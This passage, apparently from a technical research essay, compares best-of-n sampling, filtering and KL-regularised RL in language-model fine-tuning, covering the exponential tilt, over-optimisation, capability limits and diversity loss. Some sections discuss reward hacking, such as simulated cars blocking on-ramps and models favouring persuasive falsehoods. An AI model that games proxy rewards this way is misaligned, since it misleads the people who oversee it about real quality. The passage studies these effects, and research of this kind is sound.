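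A related worry was that a model would lose its diversity before the KL penalty had any effect. Chan's answer was to increase the penalty. Dymetman has since described one way a weak penalty could cause this, using an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass a test. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and keeps almost the same mix of passing outputs as the filtered base model. The other passes 98% of the time but returns the same output 88% of the time. The second model scores higher on the penalised objective once λ falls below about 0.06. A weak penalty can therefore favour a small gain in the pass rate over diversity if the model can't represent the filtered distribution.

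### Competition between the submodules

The example applies to RL but not to best-of-n. Since best-of-n also over-optimises, Marks was sceptical that the example had much to do with the over-optimisation seen in RLHF. Marks thought it was mainly useful for expressing the idea that RL strengthens a capability according to how much it causes high scores, whereas the effect of filtering depends only on how well the capability correlates with them.

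Paul Christiano objected to how the model handles competition between submodules. Because the weights add up to 1, the trained model can't increase truth and persuasiveness together beyond a certain point, but filtering can, by drawing many outputs and keeping the best. Christiano worried that this setup leads directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning always trades truth for persuasion while conditioning can improve both. He added that, with a KL penalty, the two methods can differ in this way only because of a capability limit.

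Marks replied that fixed Gaussian submodules would prevent an exact match with the tilt even if the weights could be any real numbers. Marks distinguished this capability limit from two others in the example, but agreed that the competition for weight was the most doubtful part and had no idea how far real capabilities trade off against one another.

Suppose instead that each weight can vary between 0 and 1 independently of the others. RL without a penalty then raises wA and wC to 1 and puts no pressure on wB. If wB stays at 1/3, the average persuasiveness is 3 and the average truth is 1.33, twice the base model's average truth. Base-model outputs with a persuasiveness of 3 have an average truth of 1.67, so selection still gives more truth at equal persuasiveness. But training now increases truth, so the complete loss of truth in the original example depended on competition between the weights.

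Some competition between truthfulness and persuasiveness is still plausible. Marks argued that a model can't imitate an economist writing an excellent paper while also imitating a deceptive agent that writes economics papers as a means to some other end. Kwa and colleagues also give limited resources as one reason why extreme optimisation of a proxy could reduce true quality. For example, a response has a limited length, so a model that uses more of it on confident phrasing has less room for evidence. It remains unclear whether the competition is as strict as in Marks's model.

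### Correlation under the base model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on a similar idea. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

One of their tasks is to control a few autonomous cars in simulated traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is based on total commuting time. In human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. RL produced a policy in which the autonomous cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so we couldn't predict it from the correlation in their driving.

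Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on this and several other tasks. When fine-tuning a language model, they used a smaller reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The KL penalty applies to the policy's choice of action at each step, and the results shown are for the best penalty weight on each task.

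| Task | Base policy | RL, no penalty | RL, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model fine-tuning | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.3 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 |

Without a penalty, RL broke the correlation on every task, as Dalrymple predicts in the third step. With the best KL penalty, the true reward improved for the language model and in traffic control, and hardly changed on the other two tasks. In glucose monitoring, small changes to each insulin dose added up to very different glucose levels. A chatbot's response counts as a single action, so a KL penalty on whole responses doesn't have this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test filtering or best-of-n, so their results aren't evidence for or against Dalrymple's fourth step.

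They also prove how much of the true reward a positive correlation guarantees. Let ρ be the correlation under the base model, and measure gains in standard deviations of the base model's outputs. For a language model, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/ρ) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the average squared difference between an output's probability ratio and 1.

In the three-submodule example, where ρ is 0.5, this bound guarantees some gain in truth only for tilts of up to about 0.28 nats. For the 2.25-nat tilt, it allows truth to fall by 5.7 points, although truth rises by 0.5. The bound is loose because it covers every relationship between truth and score that has this correlation, including cases where the highest-scoring outputs are false. In Marks's model, truth and persuasiveness are jointly Gaussian, which rules those cases out.

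### Reversing the correlation

Dalrymple's argument also depends on the correlation being positive. It is positive in Marks's model because Marks assumes that A, the submodule that makes outputs persuasive in the same way every time, also makes them true. Replacing a with 2 − a in the formula for truth reverses the sign without changing any averages. A's contribution then becomes less true as it becomes more persuasive, and the correlation is −0.5.

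Filtering, best-of-n and the tilt now lower truth by half a point for each point of persuasiveness gained. At an average persuasiveness of 2, truth falls to 0.17. RL on the weights gives the same result as before, because that result depends only on the submodules' averages.

The table adds two other cases. In one, A is more persuasive than C. In the other, A produces persuasive falsehoods, so a counts against truth.

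| Case | Truth, base model | Truth, filter or tilt | Truth, RL on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| μA = 2 and μC = 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Correlation reversed, same averages | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| A persuasive and false | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

All the steered outputs in the table have an average persuasiveness of 2. In two of the four cases, unpenalised RL on the weights produces more truthful outputs than filtering. When A is true and the most persuasive submodule, RL puts all the weight on A, while filtering leaves a third on C. When A produces persuasive falsehoods, RL moves the weight to C, which has no effect on truth. Breaking the correlation between persuasiveness and truth reduces truthfulness only if that correlation was positive.

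The sign of the correlation can differ between prompts, which creates a tension between Dalrymple's first two steps. Well-reasoned writing may well be more accurate across internet text as a whole, but filtering and best-of-n compare answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers. If the base model doesn't know the answer to a question, its possible outputs include confident inventions and honest admissions of ignorance. Raters who prefer the inventions, as in step 1, create a negative correlation on that prompt. Filtering then preserves the negative correlation and selects the inventions. Experiments on persuasion can help show how often this happens by measuring whether raters find false answers more convincing than true ones.

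## What a single trained model can and cannot represent

In Marks's three-submodule example, the model lost its truthfulness because RL could change only the weights. Paul Christiano drew a general lesson from the example in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's post, which is that if RL has a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch can come only from a capability limit.

### Christiano's claim

By its formula, the tilt leaves the distribution of truth unchanged at each level of persuasiveness. So if a trained model's outputs are less truthful than equally persuasive outputs from the base model, the trained model hasn't reached the tilt. If training also found the best available weights, no weights can produce the tilt.

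Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised reinforcement learning can also differ because their targets are different distributions. A more capable model would still have this problem, and fixing it requires changing the reward.

Training can also fail to find the best available weights. The gap between the tilt's score on the RL objective and the best weights' score is due to a capability limit, and any further shortfall is due to training. In Marks's example at λ = 2/9, the tilt scores 1.50 and the best weights score 1.21, so the capability limit accounts for a shortfall of 0.29. Nobody knows the best weights for a real language model, so a measured shortfall can't be divided between the two causes.

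Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the training part of the gap can be large even when the model can represent the ideal policy. They assume that this policy belongs to a simple class of models, which reweight the base model using a linear function of fixed features. They prove that if an algorithm explores only with models from this class and returns one of them, it cannot both learn from little reward data and run in polynomial time. An algorithm that draws extra samples from the base model at inference time can do both, provided the base model produces good outputs often enough.

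### Three capability limits

Marks replied to Christiano by distinguishing three limits in the example:

- Architecture: a weighted sum of three fixed Gaussians can't match the tilt or the filtered distribution.
- Latent abilities: the submodules can produce only so much truth and persuasiveness.
- Control: the submodules compete for weight.

Marks thought Christiano's point was about the architecture, and was fairly comfortable with that part of the example. Multiplying a language model's distribution by exp(r/λ) should give a rather strange distribution, so Marks didn't expect a fine-tuned model to approximate it well. Both worried most about the example's treatment of control, and Christiano also doubted its treatment of latent abilities. They were judging whether the example is realistic, not which limit does the most harm.

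A lack of latent ability also limits best-of-n sampling, but best-of-n can pick out rare outputs that happen to score well. In the numerical example, no setting of the model's weights raises average persuasiveness above 2, but about one base output in 90,000 reaches 3.

Later theory supports Marks's expectation about the architecture. The reason lies in how a language model writes.

### What the next token depends on

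A language model generates each token before the rest of the output exists. To match the tilted distribution, it must give each token a probability that correctly accounts for every possible continuation.

The target probability of a prefix is the sum of the target probabilities of all outputs that begin with it. Write V(prefix) for the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's continuations of that prefix. The sum is then π0(prefix) · V(prefix)/Z, and dividing the sums for two successive prefixes gives

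π\*(token | prefix) = π0(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix).

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states this rule for any non-negative weight on complete outputs. For best-of-n, V is therefore the average of n · Fⁿ⁻¹ over the continuations, with the usual correction for ties.

Suppose an answer has two equally likely openings, one bold and one safe. After the bold opening, the final score is 0 or 2 with equal probability. After the safe opening, it is always 1. Both openings have an average score of 1, but at λ = 1 the bold opening has V = (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19 and the safe one has V = e = 2.72. The tilt therefore raises the probability of the bold opening from 50% to 61%.

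| | Base model | Tilt, λ = 1 | Best-of-4 | Token-level update, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold opening | 50% | 61% | 69% | 50% |
| Score 0 | 25% | 7% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Score 1 | 50% | 39% | 31% | 50% |
| Score 2 | 25% | 53% | 68% | 44% |

The last column shows the result of applying the exponential reweighting one token at a time, based on how much each token changes the expected score. The two openings have the same expected score, so their probabilities don't change. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that token-level targets of this kind combine into the tilt only under a special condition, which this example violates. An algorithm can therefore miss the tilt because it has a different target, even if the model could represent the tilt.

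V is usually very hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prefix has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible continuations of 500 tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the simple example of computing the probability that a text of a given length will end in the word "love". Even this requires summing over all texts that end that way, and no efficient exact method is known. Best-of-n adds another difficulty, because F depends on how an output ranks among all the base model's possible responses to the prompt.

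A model that writes from left to right could represent any tilt if it had unlimited computation. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that every distribution over complete outputs of limited length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, as long as the distribution gives every output a nonzero probability. Real models have a fixed computation budget. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* that a standard model computes every token in a single pass through the network, however difficult that token is.

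An approximation to V may be good enough, but small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and a filter rejects any output that contains a *c*. The filtered distribution uses *a* and *b* equally often. If a model overestimates V by 5% after every *a*, 51.2% of the letters it writes will be *a*. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution is 0.0003 nats per letter, but it reaches 0.3 nats after 1,000 letters and 3 nats after 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that errors don't build up this way if the estimates of V are exactly right for some other score.

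### A nearby target that no known model can represent

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. A computer can evaluate it in about a microsecond, but no known method finds a text that produces a desired pattern of bits much faster than trying one text after another.

Suppose the prompt contains a fresh random string and asks for 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. An answer passes if the SHA-256 hash of the string and the answer together begins with 20 zero bits. If the base model writes characters at random, each answer passes with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in 1,050,000.

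Best-of-a-million therefore returns a passing answer 61% of the time. A filter always returns one, after about a million draws on average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the tilt at λ = 0.05 passes 99.8% of the time. The filtered distribution is ln 2²⁰ = 13.9 nats from the base model. By this measure, it is much closer than the text that Chan said RL regularly finds, which is 30 or more nats away.

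Yet nobody knows how to build a language model that reaches this target by writing the answer directly. The first 20 or so characters are easy, because every choice leaves almost the same share of passing continuations. But with five characters left, on average only one of the 16⁵ (1,048,576) possible continuations passes, and after 37% of prefixes none does. To choose the next character correctly, the model would have to do the equivalent of about a million hash calculations in one pass, each with 64 successive rounds of mixing.

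This relies on the assumption that SHA-256 has no exploitable weakness, which nobody has proved.

The random string in the prompt prevents memorisation. If the prompt were always the same, training could store one passing answer in the weights, and the model would pass every time. But the base model writes any particular 32-character answer with probability 1/16³², so the KL divergence would be 88.7 nats. At λ = 0.05, the penalty would be 4.4 points, for a gain of one point. Even with a million stored answers, the KL divergence would be 74.9 nats, because they would be a tiny fraction of the about 3 × 10³² passing answers, which the filtered distribution makes equally likely.

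The size of the KL divergence between a distribution and the base model therefore doesn't determine how hard the distribution is to represent. KL divergence measures how rare the desired outputs are under the base model, not how much computation it takes to write one. In the three-letter example, the distribution over 100-letter outputs without a c is 40.5 nats from the base model. Filtering would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ draws to find one such output, but a model can represent this target just by never writing c.

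### Formal limits

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that some distributions are easy to score but hard to generate one token at a time. Their example uses the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Each string in their distribution is a formula followed by a solution. A short calculation can check such a string and give its relative probability.

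Predicting the next token is much harder. Lin and colleagues convert any formula into a second one that always has a solution beginning with 0, but has a solution beginning with 1 only if the original formula is solvable. When the second formula is a model's input, the correct probability that the next token is 1 is above zero exactly when the original has a solution. A model that could always compute this probability quickly could therefore be used to solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

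The theorem applies to any finished model whose size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, regardless of how much data and computation went into training it. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means roughly that no model of this kind can solve satisfiability at every length, however its weights were found. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Researchers widely believe it, but nobody has proved it.

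The problem remains even if the model only has to be approximately right. Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues construct a distribution for which no such model approximates all the non-zero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to filtering. They prove that if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient base model and a fast pass-or-fail test for which no efficient next-token model can produce the filtered distribution, even though filtering the base model's outputs does. They therefore recommend training a model to approximate the filtered distribution, then rejecting any outputs that still fail the test.

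These theorems confirm that the capability limit exists, but they don't show that selection is practical where training fails. If the prompt contains a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, and the base model guesses at random, filtering would need about 10³⁰ draws. The theorems also describe worst-case behaviour as texts grow longer, so they don't determine what a given model can do at 500 tokens. Lin and colleagues leave open whether this kind of difficulty is typical or exceptional.

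When filtering is practical, the limit is the amount of computation a model can do per token. If one base output in n passes the test, a program can estimate V for each possible next token by having the base model complete the text many times and counting the completions that pass. This takes at least on the order of n completions per token. A program can therefore approximate the next-token probabilities of any target that filtering can reach in practice, but it may need n times more computation than one forward pass provides. In the hash example, n is about a million. For a test that a tenth of outputs pass, the extra work is much smaller, and a trained network may learn a shortcut that avoids most of it.

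### Learning to generate and learning to check

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. A reward model only has to score finished outputs, while a policy has to reflect the value of every possible prefix.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) used this gap to explain why training with a reward model often works better than training on preferences directly. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 new responses per prompt, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

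The second procedure adds no human information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two procedures have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards and training is exact. In practice, the results differed. The table gives Swamy and colleagues' figures for the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, for two sizes of the Pythia language model.

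| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on new samples ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

One proposed explanation is that a good reward is often simpler than its optimal policy, so a network can learn the reward from fewer examples. RL then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy gave almost the same best-of-n results as reward models the same size as the policy.

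If this is right, the advantage should disappear when generating is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had almost no continuation to plan for. The reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score was the overlap with a human-written reference summary. A network that can compute this score must already contain the reference and could copy it out. The reward model gave no improvement on this task.

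These results fit the explanation, although the two-word task also used preferences from GPT-4o rather than from people. The results mainly concern how much data a network needs to learn a policy, not whether any weights can represent it. The summarisation models kept improving with further training, so their earlier weaknesses weren't capability limits in Christiano's sense. The hash example is an extreme case of the same gap between representing a policy and learning it, and more data wouldn't help there.

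### Written reasoning and tools

The limits described so far apply to a model that writes its answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning first can do more computation before it answers.

A single trained model can imitate best-of-n within one output. If it writes n independent attempts, scores them correctly and repeats the best one, its final answers have exactly the best-of-n distribution. The output is at least n times as long as a single attempt. The model must also be able to calculate the score. It can often recheck a sum or a proof, but it can't reproduce a reward model's scores unless it has learned to predict them.

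Reasoning also lets a model abandon a bad start. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a case in which the estimate of V arrives one token late, so it can't help choose the current token, and sampling token by token does no better than the base model. But the estimate shows whether the previous token was a mistake, so they propose a sampling method that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again. A model that reasons in writing can start a new attempt too, although it can't delete the earlier one.

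Lin and colleagues prove that if a model may write hidden text before its visible output, the outputs it can produce may form any set whose members have short, easily checked proofs of membership. For example, a model can produce the set of satisfiable formulas by first choosing a solution in hidden text and then writing a formula that fits it. Hidden text after the visible output does not expand the range of sets a model can produce.

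The order in which text is generated also matters for factoring. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes the number first would have to factor it to sample the rest correctly, and cryptographers assume this is infeasible for large primes. Hidden reasoning solves this if the model is free to choose the number, because it can pick the primes first, but the model still has to factor a number supplied in the prompt.

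For the hash task, reasoning alone is too slow. Working out one hash in writing would take thousands of tokens, so a million hashes would take billions. With a tool that runs code, the model can write a short program that tries random answers until one passes, which takes about a second on an ordinary computer. With a limit of ten million tries, the program fails about once in 14,000 runs. When it succeeds, its answers have exactly the filtered distribution.

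The KL penalty can still prevent RL from finding this solution, because it normally applies to everything the model writes, including reasoning and code. Suppose the base model would write the search program only once in e³⁰ outputs. A model that always writes it then has a KL divergence of 30 nats from the base model. At λ = 0.05 the penalty is 1.5 points, but passing adds only one point, so the optimal model stays close to the base model and almost always fails. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.3 points, so writing the program is worthwhile.

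The unrestricted tilt would produce passing answers at either value of λ. At λ = 0.05, it would do so mainly by raising the probability of directly written answers that happen to pass. These are only 13.9 nats away, but no known model can pick them out in a single pass. If the base model already wrote the program in 1% of its outputs, the move would be only 4.6 nats, and RL would make it at both values of λ. Best-of-n would then also need about 100 draws on average to find a passing answer.

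## How close real training comes

Training may not find weights that produce the target distribution, even when such weights exist. The best-known measurements come from the 2022 overoptimisation study, which compared best-of-n and RL on the same task.

### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models that had already learned from human-written demonstrations, and trained them with PPO against proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For each method they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and tried out formulas until they found ones that fitted:

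- best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)
- RL: gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

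By these formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks. The gain from RL is still 61% of its maximum at four times the divergence where it peaks, and falls to zero at 7.4 times.

RL reached a given score at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Under PPO, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

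RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. RL at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher than best-of-n's.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers added a KL penalty. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score there unchanged. The gold score levelled off sooner, as if training had stopped early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

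The RL curve also describes methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation.

### How the 2022 discussion used them

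Both sides found support in these results. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post cited the similar relation between proxy and gold scores for the two methods as evidence that RL is no worse than best-of-n, but doubted that this was very informative about the long term. Chan pointed out that RL ends up further from the base model than best-of-n at the same proxy score.

One commenter blamed the missing KL penalty for the extra distance, but another noted that runs with the penalty also drifted more than best-of-n at equal proxy scores.

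The experiment compares a learned score with the judgements it imitates, but Dalrymple was more worried about the gap between a rater's quick verdict and the verdict that careful deliberation would produce. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their gold scorer is itself a reward model, so an answer that it wrongly scores highly counts as good.

We also can't use the curves to test Dalrymple's claim about causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to extremal Goodhart, and they expect causal Goodhart to look much like ordinary noise in their data. The gold score would have kept rising with independent Gaussian noise alone.

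### What the extra KL divergence measures

The extra KL divergence tells us how far a trained model is from the exponential tilt. Take the tilt with the same mean score as the trained model π. Dymetman's identity then gives

KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖π0) − KL(π\*‖π0).

Any KL divergence beyond the tilt's at that score therefore equals the distance from the tilt. The formula also holds for averages over prompts if λ is the same for every prompt.

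For example, suppose the scores are Gaussian and an RL model gains 2.51 standard deviations, the same as best-of-100, with a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference model. The tilt achieves this gain with a divergence of 3.14 nats, so the RL model is 16.9 nats from the tilt. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats from the reference model and is 0.5 nats from the tilt.

By this measure, PPO in 2022 ended far from the tilted distribution. In 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues still found that PPO and GRPO scored well below the best possible score at a given KL divergence.

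A large KL divergence from the base model isn't necessarily harmful. If a model learns to open every answer with a polite phrase that the base model uses once in 22,000 answers, this alone adds 10 nats. Gao and colleagues note that some changes raise the KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

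### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample from it follows the distribution of the highest-scoring of n samples from the original model. The simplest method draws n outputs per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, this produces exactly the best-of-n distribution.

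Gui and colleagues found that training a model to imitate best-of-n winners barely improved on the starting model. A likely reason is that the winners carry little information about what made them win. For n = 8, a perfect imitator assigns the winning text a log-probability only 1.2 nats higher on average than the base model does. The log-probability of a response a few hundred tokens long varies by far more than that for reasons unrelated to the score.

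Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n outputs. Take the logarithm of how many times likelier an output is under best-of-n than under the base model. On average, the difference between the best and worst draws is

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, the best-of-n distribution's log-probability ratio to the base model is on average 18.1 nats higher for the best sample than for the worst. This margin is a much stronger training signal than the distribution's KL divergence from the base model, which is 1.2 nats. BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best samples with a squared penalty for deviating from this margin.

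The margin is correct only on average, so the second term alone doesn't target best-of-n exactly. For n = 2, the distribution that minimises this term is proportional to π0 · exp(2F). That distribution wins 65.7% of comparisons with the base model, against 66.7% for best-of-2. The error is mild, since no distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher win rate.

On a dialogue task about helpful and harmless answers, with n = 8, BoNBoN achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods that changed response length by a similar amount. True best-of-8 wins 88.9% of the time if there are no ties. Gui and colleagues judge the imitation by win rate and length, so their results don't show how well the rest of the distribution matches.

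Sessa and colleagues' BOND and Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-n use the reward ln F, introduced earlier. Maximising it with the matching KL penalty minimises KL(π‖best-of-n), whereas fine-tuning on best-of-n winners minimises KL(best-of-n‖π). The two can give different results when the model can't match the best-of-n distribution exactly. Minimising KL(π‖best-of-n) mainly penalises outputs that best-of-n would rarely return, so the model may drop some good answers. Fine-tuning on winners penalises missing any of them, so the model may also give probability to poor answers that lie between them.

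BOND trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution by minimising a weighted mixture of forward and backward KL divergence. It also updates its reference model during training, so that it doesn't need a large n all at once. Amini and colleagues minimised only the backward KL divergence. Their trained models came close to best-of-n without matching it, and more often than not achieved better combinations of reward and KL divergence than ordinary KL-regularised RL.

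### The path that training takes

Training can depart from the tilt even if the model can represent every distribution and the score is exact. To see why, give each output its own adjustable log-weight. Let A(y) be the output's advantage, meaning its score minus the current average score. In one small step of size η, the log-weight of y rises by

- η · A(y) under natural policy gradient,
- η · π(y) · A(y) under the ordinary gradient.

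Natural policy gradient takes the step that raises the score most for a given KL divergence between successive models, whereas ordinary gradient ascent takes the step that raises it most for a given size of parameter change.

After natural-gradient steps whose sizes sum to t, each output's log-probability has changed by t · r(y) plus a constant shared by all outputs. The model's distribution is then proportional to π0 · exp(t · r), which is the tilt with λ = 1/t. Natural policy gradient therefore passes through all the tilts in turn, from the base model towards the top-scoring outputs. Stopping at time t has the same effect as a KL penalty with λ = 1/t. If training includes a KL penalty, the model follows the same path and converges to the tilt for that λ.

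The ordinary gradient leaves this path because of the extra factor π(y). Suppose the base model gives a common correct answer 8% of the time, a rare correct answer 2% and wrong answers 90%. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The table compares the tilt with ordinary-gradient training that has no penalty and stops at the same success rate. It treats all wrong answers as one output.

| | Base model | Tilt | Ordinary gradient |
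|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 8% | 72% | 86.8% |
| Rare correct answer | 2% | 18% | 3.2% |
| Wrong answer | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

The common answer started out four times as likely as the rare one, and the tilt keeps this ratio. Ordinary-gradient training raises the ratio to 27. Best-of-22 would return almost the same mixture as the tilt, so in this case training produces less varied answers than best-of-n sampling would.

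*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same effect in GRPO. In the report's model, each batch raises the log-weight of a behaviour in proportion to the behaviour's average advantage multiplied by the share of outputs that show it. If the advantage over the alternative stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% of outputs therefore takes 9.4 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Along the tilt path, it would take only 1.5 times as long.

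The report also predicts how far the reward will rise. In its equation, the reward rises with the remaining spread of scores among outputs to the same prompt, up to the pass@k ceiling. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, which for a pass-or-fail score is also the success rate of best-of-k. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains of reward components across 318 runs, and they were more accurate than predictions from the ceiling alone.

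A neural network adds another complication, because its outputs share weights. Under an ordinary gradient step, the log-probability of y changes in proportion to

Σ π(y′) · A(y′) · K(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. K measures how much a weight change that makes y′ likelier also makes y likelier. To follow the tilt path, this sum would have to equal A(y), up to a shared constant. Nothing in ordinary training ensures that. A reward for one answer can strengthen a different answer that the network produces in a similar way, including an answer to another prompt. This gives a concrete form to Erik Jenner's remark that training intervenes on the mechanism behind the outputs.

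### Loss of diversity

A KL penalty can repair the loss of variety in the example. At λ = 0.228, the tilt in the table is the optimum. In the ordinary-gradient model, the common answer has a penalised score of 0.46 and the rare answer 0.89, so further training moves probability back to the rare answer. At λ = 0.01, the scores are closer, at 0.98 and 0.995, so the correction is much weaker. In both cases the correction is slow at first, because the update for the rare answer is proportional to its small probability.

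Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 100 possible actions in four equal groups, two of which earn a reward. Models trained with GRPO kept choosing actions from both rewarded groups at every positive penalty weight they tried. Models trained to imitate a copy of themselves that had seen a correct answer collapsed onto one group, whatever the penalty.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs whose nodes were named after birds, fruits and other things. Each path to a target passed through a chain of nodes of one kind, so they measured how many strategies a model used by counting the kinds that appeared in 64 sampled answers. Training with GRPO and a KL penalty still produced relatively low diversity. Diversity rose considerably when they added a reward for using different chains from the model's other answers to the same question.

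This doesn't prove that GRPO missed the tilt. Some paths in the training graphs had 11 nodes and others 15, and the longer ones were harder to write out correctly. The base model would therefore succeed less often after choosing a long path, so the tilt would also favour short paths. The tilt preserves the relative probabilities of any two correct answers, but it shifts probability towards strategies that succeed more often.

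Next-token entropy, the usual measure of diversity, did not reflect these differences, because a model can vary its wording while always following the same plan. Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend checking how quickly additional samples solve new problems. If the first sample is usually right but further samples add little, the model has probably lost alternatives that best-of-n on the base model could still find.

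Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a starting model shapes the result of RL.

### Estimating and setting the penalty

The penalty can work as intended only if training measures the KL divergence correctly. In practice, training estimates it by averaging ln(π/π0) over the current batch of sampled outputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's outputs is a text whose log-probability is 1,000 nats higher than under the base model. Such texts add one nat to the KL divergence, but about 90% of batches of 100 outputs won't contain any.

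Gui and colleagues warn that training against an estimate of KL divergence lets the optimiser exploit errors in the estimate. In their experiments, trained models differed widely in response length, but the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't require a KL estimate.

A programming choice can even remove the penalty. If the program adds the average of ln(π/π0) to the training loss and differentiates it while treating the samples as fixed, the expected gradient is zero. The reason is that the base model's probabilities don't depend on the weights, and

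Σ π(y) · ∇ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The KL penalty then adds noise without pulling the model back toward the reference model. Subtracting the penalty from the score, as in the training loop described at the start, avoids this mistake.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty, as Lambert reports of several 2026 recipes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues defend applying KL-regularised theory to such runs, arguing that training starts from the base model and rarely continues to convergence, so the model usually stays close to it. But a model can stay close to the base model without staying on the tilt path. In the example with two correct answers, the ordinary gradient used only 0.11 nats more than the tilt but lost most of the rare answer.

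Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's own limit on each update greatly slows drift from the starting model. The limit also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why.

How much drift is sensible depends on how much the developer knows about quality. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the number of comparisons M behind the reward model. For Gaussian quality scores with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise true quality by more than

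σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible responses that are suitable for a given prompt. They recommend letting the budget grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

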